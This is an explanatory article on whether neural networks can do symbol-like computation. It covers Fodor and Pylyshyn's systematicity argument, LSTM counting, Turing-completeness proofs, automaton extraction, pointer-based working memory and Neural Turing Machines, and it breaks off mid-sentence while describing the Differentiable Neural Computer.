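# Symbol-like computation in neural networks with working and external memory, and what it means for explaining them

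## What does it mean for a neural network to compute with symbols?

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training adjusts these strengths step by step until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. A conventional computer program instead stores symbols, such as names and numbers, and applies explicit rules that a programmer wrote. Logic, arithmetic and grammar seem to need this kind of computation, because their rules hold whatever the names or numbers are. Cognitive scientists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether neural networks can compute with symbols in this way too, and networks that write fluent text and working code have revived the dispute.

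Symbol-like processing is computation that applies the same operation to whatever value a variable holds.

### Who saw whom

"Ann saw Bill" and "Bill saw Ann" contain the same words but describe different events. A rule-following program might store "Ann saw Bill" as the record SAW(seer = Ann, seen = Bill), and store "Bill saw Ann" with the names exchanged. It answers "Who saw someone?" by returning whatever name is in the seer place. This rule doesn't depend on the particular name, so it also works for names the programmer never thought of.

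In that rule, the seer is a variable, a named place that can hold different values, and Ann is its current value. Linguists and psychologists describe the same arrangement as a role, "the one who sees", and a filler, whoever occupies that role. Variable binding is the temporary link between a variable and its value that lets a system retrieve the value later. The link has to be temporary because the next sentence may make Bill the seer. Programs usually bind variables by indirection, which means using one representation as a pointer to find another. The program stores the address of the place that holds the seer's name, goes to that address, and reads whatever is there.

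Neural networks represent words as vectors (lists of numbers), and the simplest way to represent a sentence is to add up the vectors of its words. Suppose Ann is (1, 0, 2), saw is (0, 3, 1) and Bill is (2, 1, 0). "Ann saw Bill" and "Bill saw Ann" then both add up to (3, 4, 3), because order makes no difference to a sum, and no later stage of the network can tell the two sentences apart, however long it is trained.

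One repair is to give each word a separate vector for each role, so that Ann-as-seer differs from Ann-as-seen. Some network researchers had suggested this, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that it fails when a sentence has two verbs. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally becomes the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary becomes the same set, because nothing in "Mary-patient" ties Mary to the loving rather than the hating.

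A more specific feature, such as John-agent-loves-Mary, would separate the two beliefs, but the number of features then approaches the number of sentences. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, there are 100 million sentences of the form "Ann saw Bill", and each needs its own feature. A rule-following program would need only the 1,100 words. Even with all those features, the scheme cannot distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

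### Compositionality, productivity and systematicity

A rule-following program avoids the explosion because its representations are compositional. An expression is compositional if its parts and the way they are combined determine its meaning. "Brown cow" is compositional, unlike "kick the bucket" in the sense of dying.

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two readings of the principle of compositionality. It may be a fact about a language, or a hypothesis that speakers work out a sentence's meaning by combining the meanings of its parts. The paper illustrates the difference with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans that has ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 sentences. A speaker could understand every sentence either by knowing twenty word meanings and a way to combine them, or by knowing a list of 100 unrelated sentence meanings.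 To tell which, Evans proposed introducing a new name in a single sentence and seeing whether the speaker can then understand it with the other nine predicates. Researchers now test neural networks in much the same way, using out-of-distribution cases, which differ systematically from those in training.

Productivity is the ability to understand and produce indefinitely many sentences with finite means. For example, one can extend a sentence of any length by adding "and Carl saw Dora". A system is systematic if, when it can handle one combination of parts, it can also handle the related combinations. For example, anyone who understands "Ann saw Bill" also understands "Bill saw Ann".

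### The argument of 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized connectionism, the view that the mind, at the level of its thoughts, is a neural network. They defended what they called the Classical view, that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols and that these operations depend on the symbols' structure.

Classical and connectionist machines infer "A" from "A and B" in different ways. A Classical machine keeps expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" contains the expression "A" as a part. In a connectionist machine, one node stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and activity in the first excites the second. The label on the first node contains the letter A, but the labels are there for human readers, and changing them would not affect how the machine runs.

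Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the observation that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". If people learned their language by memorising a phrase book, they would often understand one such sentence but not the other, since any line can be memorised without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred this premise to productivity, which relies on an idealisation to unlimited ability that an opponent can reject. They also extended it beyond language. They thought it would be odd to find an animal that could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

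Shared parts can explain why this regularity is so general. If the thought that John loves the girl contains representations of John, loving and the girl, and each means the same thing wherever it occurs, then a mind that can form this thought already has everything it needs to think that the girl loves John.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that nothing in connectionism guarantees that a network that can represent aRb ("a stands in relation R to b") can also represent bRa. A node for aRb shares no parts with a node for bRa, so a network may contain both or only one. Spreading each representation over many units does not help, because the units in a pattern need not stand for a, R or b. In their view, learning does not help either, since it tunes the connections to whatever correlations the training examples contain. A network could infer P from premises with one, three or five conjuncts but fail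 on premises with two, four or six. They add that we don't find minds with such gaps, and that connectionism doesn't explain why.

They left networks one possible role, implementing a symbol system as electronic circuits implement a computer. Such a network would explain how brains carry out symbol processing, but the theory of thought itself would remain Classical.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that networks can behave systematically. They grant that one could build only networks that have a node for bRa whenever they have one for aRb, and that a network can implement a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. They deny that being a network explains or guarantees systematicity. So a perfect score on every behavioural test would not by itself refute them. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026), which argues against recent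 claims that training has met the challenge, illustrates this with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A plain list handles this language perfectly and is probably the most efficient way to store it. But if every speaker turns out to have all four sentences, the list doesn't explain why nobody has only three.

The philosopher David Chalmers objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. As Russin and colleagues explain the objection, the argument relies on features that all networks have, including those that implement a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that those networks are systematic, but they never explain why the argument doesn't apply to them.

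The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that symbols with parts do not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) restates his example of a symbol-processing machine whose program allows "John loves Mary" and disallows "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas reply to cases of this sort that such a program needs an additional restriction that somebody would have to justify, so symbol systems are still systematic by default. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than a guarantee, and whether a certain kind of network, after a certain kind of training, is also systematic by default is an empirical question.

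Later researchers also questioned the view of networks as collections of nodes without parts. Paul Smolensky proposed tensor products, which combine role vectors with filler vectors, to give network representations something like parts. Monner and Reggia (2013), in *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks*, suggest that training alone can produce a symbol system whose symbols are patterns of activity, with nothing in the wiring to mark them. If so, we cannot tell from a network's architecture whether it contains symbols.

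### A working test for "symbol-like"

Fodor and Pylyshyn's criterion concerns how a system structures its representations, whereas Nicholas Shea's *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021) concerns what the system does with them. Shea calls a computational step content-specific if it gives appropriate results only because of the particular contents at its input and output. For example, a network that labels photographs maps some images to "train" and others to "cherry", and the correct label for a picture of a train does not help determine the correct label for a picture of a cherry.

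A logical inference, by contrast, follows a pattern that works for any subject. From "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" it follows that Socrates is mortal. Anyone who has learned this pattern can also conclude from "All meerkats are skittish" and "Oleg is a meerkat" that Oleg is skittish. Shea calls this kind of step non-content-specific, because the reason it works has nothing to do with Socrates or Oleg. A person can reach the same conclusion by either kind of step. They might get from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" by applying a general rule of inference to the premise that dogs bark, or by a direct habit that links dogs to barking and doesn't carry over to other animals.

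We can test whether a network computes with symbols by changing a value and checking whether the same operation still gives the right result, for a reason that does not depend on which value it is. The obvious experiment is to use values, or fillers, that never occurred in training. According to *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge* (2019), earlier networks had managed role-filler binding when the input stated each filler's role, or when training and test drew on the same pool of fillers. A network that succeeds with a familiar pool may only have memorised which names go with which roles.

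The test applies to the patterns of activity that represent things, not to the arithmetic underneath. Every unit in every network multiplies and adds in the same way whatever the input, so all networks would pass a test of their arithmetic. Compositional structure is not enough to pass, because a system can respond to a well-structured representation with a special-purpose response. Shea sees strengths and weaknesses in both uniform and content-specific computation. Content-specific steps are fast once a network has learned them, but learning them takes a great deal of data. General procedures cope with new cases, but they can require a lot of computation when there is a lot of stored material to search. Shea thinks human concepts take part in both.

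### Where a network could keep a binding

A network's weights are numbers that set the strength of its connections by multiplying the signals passing between units. Training sets the weights, and they usually stay fixed while the network runs. The resulting levels of activity in the units, called activations, change with every input. This difference gives rise to what researchers call the binding problem. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) traces the problem to the fact that architecture and weights, both settled at training time, largely determine how information travels through a network. But the link between Ann and the role of seer has to form when the sentence arrives and dissolve when the next one does, so the activations or some separate store must carry it.

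A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector of activations that it updates at each step. In the simplest design the new state is h(t) = tanh(W·h(t−1) + U·x(t)), where x(t) is the vector for the current word, W and U are weights, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Each update transforms the state left by earlier words, so "Ann saw Bill" and "Bill saw Ann" can produce different final states, whereas adding up the word vectors would give the same result for both.

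Working memory is the information a system keeps active for its current task. In a recurrent network, it is the hidden state. External memory is a store that the network reads and writes, separate from its weights and hidden state. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that a Turing machine can be given more tape without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections and therefore what it computes. This objection doesn't apply to a network with external memory, because the store can grow while the weights stay the same.

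Shea suspects that extensible storage also encourages general procedures. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks are recurrent networks whose gates control what a memory cell keeps, adds and outputs. They retain past states too, but on his account they use them as one more content-specific input. Experiments are needed to determine whether this is true of a given trained LSTM.

To read from a store, a network has to choose among the stored items, and it usually does this with softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network returns a mixture of the three items in those proportions. With scores of 20, 10 and 0, the top item gets more than 0.9999 of the weight, so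 in practice the network looks up a single item. Smooth mixing helps with training because a small change in the scores makes a small change in the result, which makes it possible to calculate which way to adjust the network's parameters. Attention, the central operation of current language models, scores stored items against a query and averages them in this way.

Behaviour alone cannot show which of these mechanisms a network uses, so researchers also examine its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some piece of information from these activations. For example, researchers might record the activation vector h for thousands of sentences and look for weights w and a threshold b such that w·h exceeds b exactly when Ann is the seer. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it.

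Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. The experimenter runs the network on "Ann saw Bill" and saves one internal activation, then runs it on "Bill saw Ann" and replaces the corresponding activation with the saved one. If the answer to "Who saw someone?" switches from Bill to Ann, that activation affects the output.

The results of such methods can depend on which part of the network one examines. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied four language models. Human judgments of how similar two sentences were followed who acted on whom, but the overall similarity between the models' representations followed syntax instead. The researchers found little trace of these roles in any subset of the hidden units, though some attention heads captured them reliably, whatever the syntax.

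This leaves two questions. Can neural networks bind, look up and recombine regardless of the particular values involved, whether by design or through training alone? And does explaining what a network does require finding variables and parts inside it, or could a network get everything right without any such structure?

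## How can a recurrent network follow a rule with working memory alone?

Counting is one of the simplest rules that needs memory. Adding one is the same operation whether the count is 3 or 3,000, so a network that can count meets the definition of symbol-like processing, with the count as the value of a variable. A recurrent network without external memory has to keep that variable in its hidden state.

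Researchers study this with artificial languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. A standard example is aⁿbⁿ, which contains strings of n copies of a followed by n copies of b, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. A network that counts will succeed on n = 11, where one that has memorised the strings up to n = 10 will fail.

The simple recurrent network has trouble counting because of the tanh in its update, h(t) = tanh(W·h(t−1) + U·x(t)). A unit can rise a little with every a and fall a little with every b, but tanh keeps it between −1 and 1 and crowds the larger counts together near 1. Training can make the steps small enough for the strings in the training set, but longer strings push the unit into the range where its counts are too close to tell apart.

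### The LSTM and its gates

The LSTM, which Hochreiter (1997) introduced with Jürgen Schmidhuber, adds a second vector, the memory cell c(t), which the network updates by addition. In its now standard form, six equations define one step:

- Forget gate: f(t) = σ(Wf·h(t−1) + Uf·x(t) + bf)
- Input gate: i(t) = σ(Wi·h(t−1) + Ui·x(t) + bi)
- Output gate: o(t) = σ(Wo·h(t−1) + Uo·x(t) + bo)
- Candidate: c̃(t) = tanh(Wc·h(t−1) + Uc·x(t) + bc)
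- Memory cell: c(t) = f(t)∘c(t−1) + i(t)∘c̃(t)
- Hidden state: h(t) = o(t)∘tanh(c(t))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the values of every W, U and b.

Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per cell. The forget gate multiplies each cell's old content, so 1 keeps it and 0 erases it. The input gate controls how much of the candidate enters the cell, and the output gate controls how much of the cell's content passes to the hidden state. The 1997 design had no forget gate. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added it because, on a continuous stream of input, the content of a cell that could never reset might grow until the network broke down.

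The fifth equation makes counting possible. It has no tanh around the sum, so when the forget and input gates are both near 1, the cell changes by about c̃(t) at each step and can grow as large as the count requires.

### A counter worked by hand

Suppose we set the biases of the forget and input gates to 10 and their other weights to 0. Both gates then stay at σ(10), or about 0.99995. If the weight from the input to the candidate is 5 for an a and −5 for a b, the candidate is about 0.9999 for an a and −0.9999 for a b, since tanh(5) ≈ 0.9999. The cell therefore adds about 1 for every a and subtracts about 1 for every b. On aabb, its value is approximately 1, 2, 1, and then 0, which means that the string has equal numbers of a's and b's.

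A counter alone also accepts abab, because its count goes 1, 0, 1, 0. The network therefore needs a second unit to check that no a follows a b. This unit starts on "reading a's". The first b switches it to "reading b's", and any later a switches it to "rejected", where it stays. The network accepts a string if the counter ends at 0 and the second unit is on "reading b's".

| String | Counter | Second unit | Verdict |
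|---|---|---|---|
| aabb | 1, 2, 1, 0 | a, a, b, b | accept |
| aab | 1, 2, 1 | a, a, b | reject |
| abab | 1, 0, 1, 0 | a, b, rejected, rejected | reject |

### What trained networks do

These weights are easy to choose by hand, but training might not find them. In *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* (2001), Gers and Schmidhuber reported that LSTMs had learned both aⁿbⁿ, which is context-free, and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is context-sensitive. To their knowledge, no recurrent network had learned a context-sensitive language before. Context-sensitive languages are one level above context-free languages in the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of grammar needed to generate them.

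A later paper by Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, gives detailed results for aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The network had two memory cells. It read a string one symbol at a time and predicted which symbols could legally come next. A single wrong prediction counted as rejecting the string. After training on n from 1 to 10, ten networks handled strings up to n = 28 on average, and the best reached 52. With training up to n = 40, they made no mistakes up to n = 500, the longest strings tested. The best earlier recurrent networks trained on n up to 10 had reached only n = 12, and only in 8% of trials.

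The networks generally solved the task by using two cells as counters. The first rose with each a and fell with each b, and the second rose with each b and fell with each c. When a c arrived, the first cell's gates cleared its count.

How well the networks counted depended heavily on the training method. The same paper replaced ordinary gradient descent with a Kalman filter, which also uses information from earlier steps when it adjusts the weights. Trained this way on the same ten strings, networks reached n = 434 on average, and with one setting a network reached 10,000. A recent re-implementation, cybertronai's *anbn-anbncn*, used a modern form of gradient descent to train five networks on each language with n up to 10. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the networks reached n between 18 and 29. On aⁿbⁿ, three of the five reached 100, where testing stopped.

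Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that gates alone do not enable a network to count. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler alternative to the LSTM, updates its state by h(t) = z(t)∘h(t−1) + (1 − z(t))∘h̃(t), where z(t) is a gate and h̃(t) is a candidate between −1 and 1. The new state is a weighted average of two numbers in that range, so it stays in the range however many a's the network reads. With finite precision (a fixed number of bits per activation), a GRU unit can therefore distinguish only a limited number of counts.

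Weiss and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to n = 256. The GRU accepted strings with one b too many from n = 39 onward, well inside its training range. On random test strings the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. Plots of the activations showed LSTM cells whose values rose and fell with the count, but no clear counting units in the GRU.

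The LSTM eventually failed because its gates were not fully open or closed. If a cell adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b, it holds 1 instead of 0 after 100 of each, and one extra b brings it almost to 0. Past n = 256 the trained LSTM made this error, rejecting the correct string and accepting the one with an extra b. The network had learned the operation "add one" only approximately. Shea suspected that LSTMs use their stored states as one more content-specific input. The LSTM's counting cell is a partial counterexample, since it applies nearly the same step at every count.

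Rodríguez (2001) reported in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* that simple recurrent networks can also learn to count within limits. Some of his networks stored counts in trajectories that depended on slight displacements of the hidden state. This requires precise activations, as does the best-known proof about what recurrent networks can compute.

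### Turing-complete on paper

A counter records how many symbols have arrived but not which ones. Weiss and colleagues prove that no machine with a fixed number of counters can recognise the language of strings such as abbxbba, in which the part after the x is the first part reversed. For example, a machine with three states and two counters, each of which changes by at most one per symbol, can be in at most 3 × 41² = 5,043 configurations after 20 symbols. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, strings of 20 a's and b's, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same configuration. The machine then accepts both or rejects both whatever follows, although a given second half can match only one of them.

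A stack solves this problem. It is a pile of symbols in which only the top one is accessible, so a machine can push the first half onto the stack and then compare the second half with the symbols it takes off. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) showed in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that a recurrent network can keep a stack in the activation of a single unit.

A recurrent network can store a stack of 0s and 1s as a fraction q in base 4, where the digit 1 stands for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. An empty stack is q = 0. To push a 0, the network computes q/4 + 1/4, and to push a 1, it computes q/4 + 3/4. For example, pushing a 1 onto an empty stack gives 0.75, and then pushing a 0 gives 0.4375. The top symbol is easy to read because q is at least 0.75 if a 1 is on top and less than 0.5 if a 0 is on top. To remove the 0, the network computes 4q − 1, which returns q to 0.75.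 Pushing and removing symbols only require multiplying by a constant and adding, which a network's weights can do.

A Turing machine needs two stacks, one for the tape to the left of its reading head and one for the tape to the right. Siegelmann and Sontag build a network of 1,058 units that simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Recurrent networks are therefore Turing-complete, meaning that with enough time and memory they can compute anything a computer can.

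The proof depends on activations of unlimited precision. Each push adds two binary digits to q, and Weiss and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit number can hold only about 15 pushes. The construction also gives the network unlimited time after the input ends, but extra time doesn't help without unlimited precision. If each of N units stores p bits, the network has at most 2^(pN) states, so a network that keeps running without input must eventually return to a state it has already been in. Siegelmann and Sontag similarly note that a network whose units can only be on or off is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite set of states. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with finite precision recognise exactly the languages that finite automata recognise.

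Finite precision limits the LSTM too. A 32-bit cell can count in ones only up to 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, after which adding 1 leaves it unchanged. Unlike a GRU, an LSTM can count in even steps across this range, and it learns to do so in training. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) shows that fixed-precision networks can still generate nested brackets as long as the depth of nesting is limited.

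### Extracting an automaton

If a trained network behaves like a finite automaton, one can try to write down the automaton as an explanation of the network. An automaton has a list of states and a table giving the next state for each state and input symbol. It accepts a string if it finishes in one of the states marked as accepting. Four states are enough to reject exactly the strings that contain three 0s in a row. They correspond to the string so far ending in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, or having already contained three in a row.

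Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network with four recurrent units on this language and noticed that its hidden states formed clusters. They guessed that the clusters corresponded to states of an automaton. To extract it, they divided the range of each unit into q equal intervals, which splits the space of hidden states into boxes (nine boxes for two units and q = 3). The algorithm starts from the box that contains the initial state, tries 0 and 1 as the next input, and records which boxes the resulting hidden states fall in. Each new box becomes a state of the automaton, and the algorithm repeats the step from there until it finds no new boxes. A standard procedure then merges states that behave alike.

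Different values of q gave different automata for the same network, and several of them fitted all the training strings. Omlin and Giles recommend the smallest one that fits. In their main test, they trained 25 networks on 1,000 strings that a random ten-state automaton had labelled. On new strings of 1,000 symbols, the networks misclassified 4.6% on average, while the smallest fitting automata misclassified 0.02% and the other fitting automata 4.4%. The smallest automata are therefore useful for finding the rule behind the data, but they don't describe what the networks do, because they are right on strings that the networks get wrong. Vahed and Omlin (2004), in *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that automata from clustering may not match the network even on its training set.

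*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses the network to correct the automaton. The method proposes an automaton and compares it with a rough division of the network's hidden states into regions. When the two disagree about a string, the method runs the string through the network. If the automaton was wrong, the method uses the string as a counterexample to propose a better one. If the division was wrong, it splits a region. Every state in the final automaton is therefore based on strings that the network classified. The method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven small benchmark languages in under two seconds.

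The method also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One LSTM, trained to recognise simple email addresses, had 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The network's behaviour was so irregular that the method could not extract a usable automaton in 400 seconds.

Weiss and colleagues trained networks on balanced brackets nested up to 11 deep. Each automaton that the extraction method proposed was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample increased this depth by one, until it reached 8. Such an automaton has separate states for depths 3 and 7, and its transition table doesn't show that an opening bracket does the same thing at both. If the network has a counter, the automaton leaves out the most rule-like part of the mechanism.

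It is also hard to check that the automaton and the network agree on every string. Weiss and colleagues do not guarantee that they do, and *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves that even approximating the distance between a probabilistic automaton and a recurrent network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

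An automaton's states have no parts, like the single nodes that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, so an automaton that had to remember sentences would need a separate state for each sentence.

### A memory slot that points to another

Kriete, Noelle and colleagues (2013), in *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia*, used a sentence-memory task to ask how a brain could bind variables. Each of a sentence's three words was one of the same ten, so there were 1,000 possible sentences. In their model, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, holds information through sustained firing in separate patches called stripes. The basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, act as gates that control when a stripe takes in new content, keeps it or releases it, roughly as an LSTM's gates do.

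Kriete and colleagues' model stores words in one set of stripes and their addresses in another. The simplest design would instead store each word directly in a stripe for its role. When the model reads "Bob ate steak" and "ate" arrives with the label "verb", it stores the word in, say, filler stripe 2, and stores the location "stripe 2" in the verb's role stripe. When the model is later asked for the verb, the role stripe releases this address, which opens the gate of filler stripe 2, and the model outputs "ate". The role stripe works as a pointer, a technique programmers call indirection.

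The researchers trained four networks on 200 of the 1,000 sentences until the networks got 95% right, then ran three tests. The easiest used new sentences in which every word had already occurred in every role. The next combined words that had never occurred in the same sentence during training. The hardest put two words in the role of patient, the one acted upon, where they had never appeared during training.

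A simple recurrent network struggled on all three tests. A model with a stripe for each word but no pointers and no output gate passed only the easiest. All the stored words affected every answer, and the network picked up accidental patterns in which words went together. Adding an output gate, which releases one word at a time, fixed this, but the model still failed when a word appeared in a new role. Only the model with pointers did well on all three tests. Its patient stripe had never been linked with those two words, but it could handle them because it had already held the addresses of the stripes where they were stored.

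This is good evidence that pointers help, since the failures of the simpler versions show what each mechanism contributes. But the researchers built in the two sets of stripes and the connections between them, gave each filler stripe a fixed address, and supplied each word's role with the input. Training taught the network how to use these parts. The tests also used only words the network already knew, though in roles where it hadn't seen them. Kriete and colleagues note that the model can point only to locations it has used before, that those locations can hold only what it has learned to represent, and that pointers cannot nest to arbitrary depth. They regard these limits as an advantage for a theory of human thought, because people aren't perfectly systematic either.

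An ordinary LSTM does not store roles and words separately. Each of its gates reads the whole hidden state, where information about roles and words may be mixed in the same units, so what the network learns about "steak" as the patient may not carry over to "steak" as the agent. Kriete and colleagues did not test an LSTM, but their model with an output gate and no pointers, which had similar controls over storing, keeping and releasing information, failed on new pairs of role and filler.

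The size of the state is also fixed before training. Kriete and colleagues gave their model 15 filler stripes, so a sentence with 40 different words would not fit unless several words shared a stripe. A counting cell avoids this problem because it stores only one number, but a network that must remember words and their order needs room for each word.

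## What does an external memory add?

A store outside the network can provide that room, but the network has to learn where to read and write.

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, made this learnable by using softmax's smooth mixing, so that every read and write acts on all the slots at once, in very unequal proportions. The machine has a memory of N slots, each holding a vector M(i), and a controller network that takes in the input and produces the output. The controller is either an LSTM or a feedforward network, which has no hidden state. At each step, the controller also sets one or more read heads and write heads. A head is a list of weights w(i), one per slot, that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.

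### One step, worked by hand

Four equations set a head's weights, and three more use them:

- Content: c(i) = exp(β·cos(k, M(i))) / Σⱼ exp(β·cos(k, M(j)))
- Interpolation: u(i) = g·c(i) + (1 − g)·w_old(i)
- Shift: v(i) = Σⱼ u(j)·s(i − j)
- Sharpening: w(i) = v(i)^γ / Σⱼ v(j)^γ
- Read: r = Σᵢ w(i)·M(i)
- Erase: M′(i) = M(i)∘(1 − w(i)·e)
- Add: M_new(i) = M′(i) + w(i)·a

The controller produces the key k, the numbers β, g and γ, the shift list s, and the vectors e and a. The cosine, cos, measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

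Suppose the memory has three slots, (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the key is (1,0). The slots' cosine similarities to the key are 1, 0 and about 0.71. With the sharpness β at 5, the content weights are about 0.81, 0.01 and 0.19, so a read returns a blend, (0.99, 0.19). With β at 20, the first slot gets 0.997 of the weight and the third gets 0.003, so the read is practically an exact lookup.

The gate g controls whether the head uses this lookup (g near 1) or stays where it was on the last step (g near 0). The shift list s then moves the weights along the memory, wrapping round at the end. If g = 1 and s puts 0.9 on "one slot forward" and 0.1 on "stay", the weights become about 0.10, 0.90 and 0.00. This blurring would spread the head over the whole memory after many steps. Sharpening with γ = 3 undoes it by changing the weights to 0.001, 0.999 and 0.000, so the head reads (0,1), the content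 of the slot after the one that matched the key.

A write head finds its slot in the same way. With these weights, an erase vector of (1,0), and an add vector of (2,0), it changes the second slot from (0,1) to about (2,1) and hardly changes the other two.

Content lookup is convenient when the controller already has part of the content it needs to retrieve. But a program that multiplies x by y has to find x whatever its current value, so it needs x's location. Graves and colleagues point out that a slot could store its own address, so content lookup would suffice in principle. In their experiments, however, a built-in way of moving by location proved essential for some kinds of generalisation.

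### Copying, and following a pointer

In the copy task, the network receives a sequence of random eight-bit vectors and an end marker, and must then reproduce the sequence with no further input. Graves and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of 1 to 20 vectors. An LSTM with 1.35 million parameters learned these lengths almost perfectly but broke down on longer sequences, and the part it got right shrank as the sequences grew. A Neural Turing Machine with a feedforward controller had only 17,162 parameters. Neural Turing Machines copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. On a sequence of 120, one of them output a vector twice, which shifted everything after it back by one place.

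The heads' weights show how the machine copied. The write head shifted forward one slot per vector. After the marker, the read head used content lookup to jump back to the first slot, then shifted through the same slots in the same order. Graves and colleagues described this procedure in a few lines of pseudocode, which is roughly what a programmer would write.

Nothing in this procedure depends on which bits the vectors contain, so it fits the definition of symbol-like processing. The experiment tests only part of that, because training will have covered all 256 possible eight-bit vectors. Only their order and the length of the sequence were new at test time. The memory's 128 slots also limited the length, since the write head wraps around after the last slot and overwrites the start.

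Another task required a form of indirection. The network received a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors, then one of those items again as a query, and had to output the item that followed it. The Neural Turing Machine had almost solved this after 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not solved it after a million. After training on lists of up to six items, the version with a feedforward controller was nearly perfect on lists of twelve. For each item, it wrote a compressed code into a single slot. When it received the query, it recomputed the code, found the slot by content, and shifted forward by one to where the next item began, as in the worked example. Kriete and colleagues had built pointers into their model, but here training produced a pointer by combining the lookups and shifts that Graves and colleagues supplied.

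The same machine failed to count beyond the range it was trained on. In a variant of the copy task, it had to output the sequence a given number of times, up to ten in training, and then an end marker. It did well on sequences longer than those in training. When asked for more than ten repetitions, it kept copying but produced the end marker after every copy beyond the eleventh. The researchers suspect this happened because the input gave the number of repetitions as a single scaled number.

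### The Differentiable Neural Computer

*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) lists three faults in the Neural Turing Machine's memory. One block of data can overwrite another. The machine cannot free slots it no longer needs. If the write head jumps to a distant slot, the machine cannot recover the order of what it wrote before and after the jump. The paper's Differentiable Neural Computer keeps content lookup and replaces shifting with two new mechanisms.

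The first is allocation, which directs new data to the least used slots. Each slot has a usage between 0 and 1, which rises when the controller writes there and can fall after a read if the controller releases the slot. A slot's allocation weight is 1 minus its usage, multiplied by the usages of all the emptier slots. Slots with usages of 0.1, 0.9 and 1 get weights of 0.9, 0.01 and 0. Because this rule works for any number of slots, the researchers could enlarge the memory after training.

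The second is a table of temporal links, in which L(i, j) is close to 1 if the machine wrote to slot i immediately after slot j. The update is L_new(i, j) = (1 − w(i) − w(j))·L(i, j) + w(i)·p(j), where w is the current write weights and p is a record of the slot last written. If the machine writes to slot 7 and then to slot 2, L(2, 7) becomes 1. A read head can later follow this link forward from slot 7 to slot 2, or backward from 2 to 7, even though the slots are not neighbours. The controller sets how much each read head relies on content, forward links and backward links.

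The first of three sets of experiments used bAbI, a collection of 20 types of artificial question about very short stories. For example, after "John is in the playground. John picked up the football", the question is where the football is. One Differentiable Neural Computer, trained on 10,000 examples of every type, had a mean error of 3.8% and failed on two types, where failing means getting more than 5% wrong. The best earlier network trained on all the types together had an error of 7.5% and failed on six.

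In the second set, the network read a list of connections, each a triple such as (Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Central), and then answered questions about the resulting graph. Training used random graphs with random three-digit node labels, so the network could not learn the connections in advance. On the easiest task, following a given route and naming every stop, the best LSTM reached 37% accuracy on the first and simplest lesson after almost two million examples, while the Differentiable Neural Computer reached 98.8% on the last lesson after about one million.

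The researchers then tested it, without retraining, on real and invented maps:

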